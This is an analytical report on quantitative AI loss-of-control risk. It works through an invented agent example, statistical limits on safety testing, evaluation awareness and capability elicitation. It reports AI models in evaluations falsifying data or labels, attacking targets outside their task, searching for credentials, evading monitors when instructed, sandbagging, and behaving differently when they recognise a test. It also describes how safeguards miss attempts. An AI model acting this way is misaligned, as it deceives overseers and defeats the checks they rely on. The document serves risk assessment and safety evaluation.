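An AI system's own motives do appear in a model by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave 13 AI models 29 kinds of test and calculated

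loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

They then tested the models on 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The average failure rate correlated with the score at 0.84 across the 13 models. When they compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57.

The score is useful for comparing systems, but it cannot give the number of incidents per year because its factors are test scores rather than frequencies. Some of the simulated cases also pushed the models towards harm, including one that instructed the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious code. A failure in that case partly reflects obedience, so it is weak evidence of how often the same system would do this in ordinary use. The sample is also small, and five of the 13 models belong to the same family.

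### An invented example

None of these models gives bounds for an AI system's propensity, capability and safeguards in the same setting, so the numbers in the following example are invented to show how the method works. They are not estimates of any real risk.

A company gives an AI agent access to important systems. Each year there are 1,000 occasions on which the agent could cause a severe incident, and the model is

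expected severe incidents a year = 1,000 × q × c × m

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| q, propensity | chance that the agent attempts something harmful on a given occasion | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| c, capability | chance that an attempt would succeed if nothing stopped it | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| m, safeguard miss rate | chance that the safeguards miss an attempt that would otherwise succeed | 0.05 to 0.2 |

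Each input has one true value, but the company knows only its range. The result increases with all three inputs, so the risk bound runs from 0.0000025 (all at their lowest) to 0.1 (all at their highest), or from one incident every 400,000 years to one every ten years.

Pinching each input to a single value gives these reductions:

| Measure and target | q | c | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log width, any target | 65% | 22% | 13% |
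| Width, geometric midpoint | 97% | 68% | 50% |
| Width, arithmetic midpoint | 51% | 45% | 38% |
| Width, range over all targets | 2.5% to 99.9% | 0% to 90% | 0% to 75% |

The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its ends. For q, it is about 0.00003, while the arithmetic midpoint is about 0.0005, 16 times as high. Either could serve as a central estimate, but q leads c by 29 percentage points with the geometric midpoints and by only six with the arithmetic midpoints.

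The order by log width is firm because the scores depend only on the ratio of each range's upper end to its lower end, as with the earlier product of three intervals. These ratios are 1,000 for q, 10 for c and 4 for m.

However, the ranking by log width contains no more information than the three ranges do. The least reliable endpoint is probably the lower end of q, since it is hard to tell a propensity of one in a million from one in a billion. Lowering it to one in a billion raises the score for q from 65% to 79% but leaves the highest possible risk at 0.1. If the company had good evidence that q is at least 0.0001, q and c would tie at 38%.

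The order by width is much less secure, even though q ranks first at both midpoints. Learning that q is 0.0009 would reduce the width by only 12%, while learning that m is 0.1 would reduce it by 50%.

### Adding a limit

Suppose the company will accept at most 0.01 severe incidents a year. The baseline contains this limit, so the company cannot yet tell whether the agent is acceptable. The next table shows the most that a finding about one input could do:

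| Input studied | Lowest possible upper end | Highest possible lower end |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.000025 |
| m | 0.025 | 0.00001 |

Only q can bring the upper end below 0.01. With c and m at their highest values, the expected number of incidents is 100 × q, so q has to be under 0.0001. The best possible result for c, exactly 0.05, would lower the upper end only to 0.01.

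Values of q under 0.0001 cover two of the three orders of magnitude in its range but only about 10% of its length, and neither figure is the probability of a favourable result. An analyst who pinched q only to its geometric midpoint would get an upper end of 0.003 and might expect a study of propensity to bring the risk bound within the limit. Pinching q to its arithmetic midpoint gives an upper end of 0.05, five times the limit.

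The company cannot show that the agent breaches the limit by learning only one input. Even if q were 0.001, the other two inputs could still be low enough to keep the expected number at 0.0025. To show a breach, the company would need to learn both q and c and find that their product is above 0.0002. For example, if c were 0.5, any q above 0.0004 would show a breach.

Propensity may be the hardest of the three to study, but the company might not need to study it. If the product of c and m turned out to be below 0.01, as it would if c were 0.1 and m were 0.08, the agent would be acceptable whatever its propensity. Pinching c and m one at a time doesn't reveal this possibility, so an analyst who stopped there would have concluded that the company had to study propensity.

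### When capability and propensity are linked

The baseline allows any value of q to go with any value of c. A link between them would rule out some pairs. Two invented extremes show how much this can matter. In the first, q rises from the bottom of its range to the top as c does, and each doubling of c multiplies q by eight. In the second, q falls from the top of its range to the bottom as c rises, and each doubling of c divides q by eight. This might happen if developers took more care over their most capable systems.

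| Link between q and c | Risk bound | Log-width reduction, q | c | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assumed | 0.0000025 to 0.1 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Rise together | 0.0000025 to 0.1 | 87% | 87% | 13% |
| One falls as the other rises | 0.000025 to 0.01 | 77% | 77% | 23% |

If q and c rise together, the bound stays the same, because its lower end already used the lowest values of both and its upper end already used the highest. But measuring c now reveals q as well, so the score for c rises from 22% to 87%. A capability study could also settle the decision, since c below 0.28 would show that the agent is within the limit and c above 0.40 would show that it is not.

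If q falls as c rises, this link alone lowers the upper end of the risk range from 0.1 to 0.01, which is exactly the limit. A company could therefore cut its calculated maximum risk tenfold by assuming the link without evidence.

The available evidence does not support a strong link in either direction. Huang and colleagues tested three models from the Qwen family with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning generally improved capability and raised the scores for misaligned motives by 18% to 33%, which suggests that the two can rise together. But this increase is much smaller than the thousandfold rise in q in the first extreme, and a higher score on a test of motives doesn't translate directly into a higher rate of harmful attempts.

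The pattern does not hold across developers. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the simulated cases. They also acknowledge that multiplying the three factors does not model finer interactions between them. An analyst therefore shouldn't use a capability score to fill in a missing propensity. Keeping the baseline without an assumed link, so that it covers both extremes, and testing the link as a separate pinch is safer.

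Even a fairly loose link between c and q would be worth finding. Suppose evidence showed that q rises with c as in the first extreme, but that each level of c still left a tenfold range for q. Pinching c to its geometric midpoint would then reduce the log width by 65%, about three times c's score without a link.

A second kind of dependence concerns how the rates are measured. In the example, c is measured only over attempts, and m only over attempts that would otherwise succeed, so the product is correct for the same reason as in SaferAI's attack steps. But evaluators may instead measure each rate over all 1,000 occasions. They might find that the agent attempts harm on up to 0.1% of them, could succeed on up to half, and would get past the safeguards on up to a fifth.

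Multiplying those rates assumes they are independent. If the agent attempts harm only where it can succeed and the safeguards will miss it, every attempt becomes an incident, and the expected number of incidents could be as high as 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a year, ten times the previous upper end. It could also be zero, if the agent never attempts harm where both conditions hold.

With this bound of 0 to 1, pinching c or m to any value in its range has no effect. Propensity is the only input worth studying alone, and to meet the limit it would have to be below 0.00001, a tenth of the earlier requirement. The company would gain more by measuring capability and safeguards when the agent attempts harm, though it may have very few such attempts to examine.

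### When the model omits a pathway

Pinching cannot reveal a cause of incidents that the model leaves out. The scores of 65%, 22% and 13% would be the same no matter how many such causes existed.

Suppose incidents can also happen without any harmful attempt, for instance because the agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes important records. If these add between 0 and 0.02 incidents a year, the total lies between 0.0000025 and 0.12. This changes the earlier results in several ways:

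- No finding about q, c or m can bring the upper end below 0.01, because accidents alone could exceed it.
- A finding about accidents can show a breach, since a rate above 0.01 is over the limit by itself.
- The log-width reduction for q now depends on the target and runs from 17% to 64%, because the model is no longer a simple product.
- The reduction for accidents runs from 2% to 83%, so neither input is certain to rank first.

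If the company could show that accidents add at most 0.005 a year, a study of propensity would be useful again, but q would have to be under 0.00005, half the earlier threshold.

Published models have gaps of this kind. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for causes the model does not describe, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets it to zero for simplicity. Murray and colleagues do not model improvements in defence or entirely new kinds of attack. They also assume attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so they leave out a factor for its safeguards.

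Omitting attacks from the model makes the upper end of the bound too low, while omitting defences makes it too high. Leaving safeguards out of the invented example (setting m to 1) would give a bound of 0.00005 to 0.5. The upper end would still be a valid ceiling for the modelled pathway, but the lower end could overstate the risk, so the company could not rely on it to show a breach.

Factors left out of the model may matter more than dependence between its inputs. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argues that the first priority is to include every consideration that could greatly change the answer. The commenter's examples include the number of attackers growing when attacks become profitable and defenders spending more when losses mount. On this view, experts who estimate total damage directly will account for such effects, while a model that multiplies narrow estimates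 will miss them.

In its reply, SaferAI concedes that the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they are static. It defends the narrow questions because experts find them easier to reason about, and because experts who estimate only a total may be imagining different scenarios. A direct estimate of the total also has no separate inputs to pinch.

The two approaches can check each other. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents for the overall risk as well as the inputs, to allow for errors in their model. If direct estimates were well above the upper end of a model's bound, the analyst would have reason to look for a missing pathway before ranking the inputs. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the model is complete, because their respondents had all read an earlier version of the report, and a pathway missing from it could easily be missing from the direct estimates too.

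## What AI evaluations can narrow in practice

Pinching the invented agent's propensity to a single value assumes that a study could find that value exactly, which no current test can do. A clean safety test lowers only the upper end of a propensity range, and most capability tests raise only the lower end of a capability range. The ranking of inputs can change if the analyst narrows each range only as far as a test could.

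### What a clean record shows about propensity

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the agent never attempts anything harmful. If its true propensity is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. If q were any higher, the testers would have seen at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

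| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on q |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 |

The company's limit of 0.01 severe incidents a year required q to be below 0.0001. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives 29,956 as the number of clean trials needed to show this. The agent has only 1,000 relevant occasions a year, so collecting that many clean trials in real use would take about 30 years. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on all 2,100 would not narrow q, because the resulting upper limit of 0.0014 is above the 0.001 the company already assumed.

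An agent that is safe enough may still fail such a test. If q is 0.00003, less than a third of the 0.0001 threshold, 30,000 trials will produce at least one attempt about 59% of the time. After one attempt, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to show that q is below the threshold.

A clean record also provides almost no information about the lower end of the range. An agent with a propensity of one in a million would have a 97% chance of passing all 30,000 trials, and one with a propensity of one in a billion would almost always pass.

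Testers who actively try to provoke harm may learn more from fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, when those prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.001 from half that rate. However, testers can estimate the 90% only by trying the campaign on models they know to be unsafe. A failed campaign is also evidence for "safe" over "unsafe" but does not put a limit on q. A campaign of a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last answer, counts as only one trial.

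### Repeated prompts are not independent trials

Testers usually write a small number of scenarios and run many variants of each. If the agent behaves well in one variant, it will probably behave well in the next, so the second variant adds less information than the first. In the extreme case, where behaviour depends only on the scenario, 30,000 runs of 300 scenarios amount to 300 trials, and the upper limit on q is 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

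A standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario (not the safeguard miss rate) and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 25 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 30,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 8,800 independent runs, and the limit rises to 0.00034. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own rate of harm. For the same numbers, that model gives a limit of about 0.0002, still twice the limit the company needs.

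Some real test suites have far fewer scenarios. Anthropic said it did not report full results from one suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios and the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the suite amounted to three independent trials, a perfect record would leave an upper limit of 63%.

Published zeros can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each of which the model could try up to 30 times. Neither count can go straight into the formula. Rounding is another problem because a reported rate of 0.0% could be anything below 0.05%,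 and 0.05% is five times the company's threshold for q.

### Test settings differ from real use

A clean record limits q only for occasions like those in the test. Suppose one real occasion in 1,000 is of a type the testers never included. The agent might attempt harm on all of those, so even with 30,000 clean trials q could be as high as 0.0011, above the top of the original range.

Kaur measured how much two well-known sets of harmful test prompts differ from 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how well the tests represent real attacks.

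Developers can reduce this gap by replaying real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a simulation based on 54,218 past internal coding tasks. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation, had the new model write that turn, and used another model to flag misbehaviour. This produced 34 flags at the second-highest severity level and none at the highest, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

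Zero events in 54,218 independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.000055, below 0.0001. But the count includes only what the monitor caught. If the monitor misses half of such actions, the limit doubles to 0.00011. OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. OpenAI also treats the simulation as evidence about internal use more than about customer use. The replays were fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real version from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

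Small changes in the setting can move the rate a long way. Two outside groups tested the same model before release:

| Simulated test | Original instructions | Changed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: falsifying data in a research task | 17 of 10,000 runs | 0 of 20,000, when told what harm false data would do |
| UK AI Security Institute: attacking targets outside the task | 60 of 499 runs | 2 of 500, when told more explicitly to stay off the internet |

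If the runs were independent, Apollo's first result would put the rate between 0.10% and 0.27%, and its second would put it below 0.015%. Both can be right because they measure the rate under different kinds of instruction. An analyst therefore needs to know how often each kind occurs in real use before combining such results into one propensity.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three developers compared, the newest model scored higher than its predecessors.

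A model may recognize that it is being tested without showing it in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of six models differed between test prompts and real ones. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on its behaviour. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so such behaviour is at least possible.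 They could make the model behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity.

Evaluators have become reluctant to draw conclusions from good behaviour in tests. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra a year later, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

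Suppose the agent recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other half provide evidence about real use, so 30,000 clean trials count as 15,000 and the limit on q doubles to 0.0002. If the agent recognises every test, the clean record puts no limit on q.

A test can also overstate the rate of harmful behaviour in real use, because a model may act carelessly when it believes that nothing real is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained the attacks in its simulations. When a model recognises a test, an analyst therefore shouldn't treat the measured rate as either an upper or a lower bound for real use.

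### Controlled studies of capability

In models of misuse, the important capability is often how much AI helps a person do something dangerous. A randomised trial can measure this directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete practical tasks that stood in for a biological procedure with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time without their usual safety filters, while the other half had only the internet.

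Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they would have needed roughly 1,000 people per group to get an interval whose upper end is twice its lower end. They got a narrower interval by combining evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than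 the main result.

Trials on a computer avoid laboratory work but can still be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had groups of 10 and 47 novices, and those in the larger group typically completed one task each. Hong and colleagues also warn that strong results on written biology tests may overstate how much AI helps in a real laboratory.

They do not present their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. More skilled users, or better tools built around the models, might have achieved more.

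### Why weak elicitation gives only a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better instructions, tools, extra training or more computing time. Success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails with one setup may still succeed with another. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability result is a lower bound, because someone else with better tools or more computing power can exceed it. A model may also underperform deliberately.

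ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules, shows how large the gap can be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing the software around GPT-5.6 Sol so that the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. An analyst who used the official score to estimate the model's ability would have been too low by a factor of three.

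ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for a later model, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter from its developer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which found that on some tasks elicitation mattered much more than model version.

The most useful design therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to know a model's average or maximum performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only averages need large samples. To find the maximum, testers can run a few long attempts and step in when a problem unrelated to the test, such as a broken website, stops the model.

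In the invented example, capability lies between 0.05 and 0.5. If the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in tests, the lower end would rise to 0.2, but the upper end would stay at 0.5. The highest possible risk would not change, so these tests could not show that the agent is safe enough.

A company that controls the agent's tools and instructions can get closer to an estimate by testing the agent in the exact setup it will use, provided the agent is trying and nobody improves the setup later.

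### How quickly a measurement expires

A dike owner can spend ten years recording waves because the waves will probably change little in that time. AI capabilities change much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for the same model with its developer's adapter.

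The March score is still correct for the March models, but it is weak evidence about the models people were using eight months later. A controlled trial can easily take that long. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published it in February 2026. Two of the developers whose models they were testing released new ones during the eight weeks of laboratory work.

Propensity measurements can also go out of date when a new model replaces the one tested. In Apollo's data-labelling test, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, while its successor did so in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. The next change may not be an improvement. Even between these two models, OpenAI found that flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, while most other kinds became rarer.

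A result can narrow an input only for the version tested, or for later versions that the analyst has good reason to think are similar. If the company will replace the agent before making its decision, the analyst should widen the interval to cover the replacement or plan to repeat the study.

### Ranking by feasible studies

The remedy, which needs less information than a value-of-information calculation, is to replace each full pinch with the interval that a feasible study could deliver, and then rank the inputs again:

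1. For each input, write down a study the company could afford, including the number of trials, the setting and the version of the agent.
2. Work out the interval that the study would leave if it went well, and the interval if it went badly.
3. Widen those intervals for repeated scenarios, recognised tests, differences from real use, weak elicitation and expected changes to the agent.
4. Pinch the input to each interval and calculate the reduction, using the same measure and settings as for the baseline.
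5. Check whether any result would bring the risk bound to one side of the limit.

For the invented agent, suppose the propensity study uses 1,200 scenarios with 25 clean runs each and a correlation of 0.1, and the agent recognises half of the scenarios as tests. The beta-binomial model then gives an upper limit of about 0.0004. For the safeguards, testers plant 400 harmful attempts and the safeguards miss 40, which gives a 95% interval from 0.072 to 0.134 for the miss rate. The capability tests show success at least 20% of the time. All three are favourable or middling results, and the table assumes that the tests represent real use:

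| Input studied | Interval after the study | Highest expected incidents a year | Reduction in that figure | Reduction in log width | Log-width reduction from a full pinch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.000001 to 0.0004 | 0.04 | 60% | 9% | 65% |
| Capability | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| Safeguard miss rate | 0.072 to 0.134 | 0.067 | 33% | 7% | 13% |

Capability moves ahead of propensity when the inputs are ranked by log width. When they are ranked by the highest expected number of incidents, which matters more for the company's limit, propensity stays first, the safeguards move up to second, and capability falls to last.

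No single study brings the upper end down to the limit of 0.01. The propensity and safeguard studies together would lower it to about 0.027, but with less confidence than in either study's bound alone, because either bound could be wrong. To reach 0.01 with the same safeguard result, the propensity study would need about 3,300 scenarios instead of 1,200.

Improving the safeguards could require much less testing. If they missed no more than 2% of attempts, the expected number of incidents would be at most 0.01 a year, even with propensity and capability at the top of their ranges. Showing a miss rate below 2% takes 149 independent planted attempts, all of them caught, compared with 30,000 clean trials for propensity. The safeguard test needs fewer trials because 2% is a far larger rate than one in 10,000. It works only if the planted attempts are as hard to catch as the agent's own would be,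 so the testers should include attempts by the agent itself, instructed to evade the safeguards.
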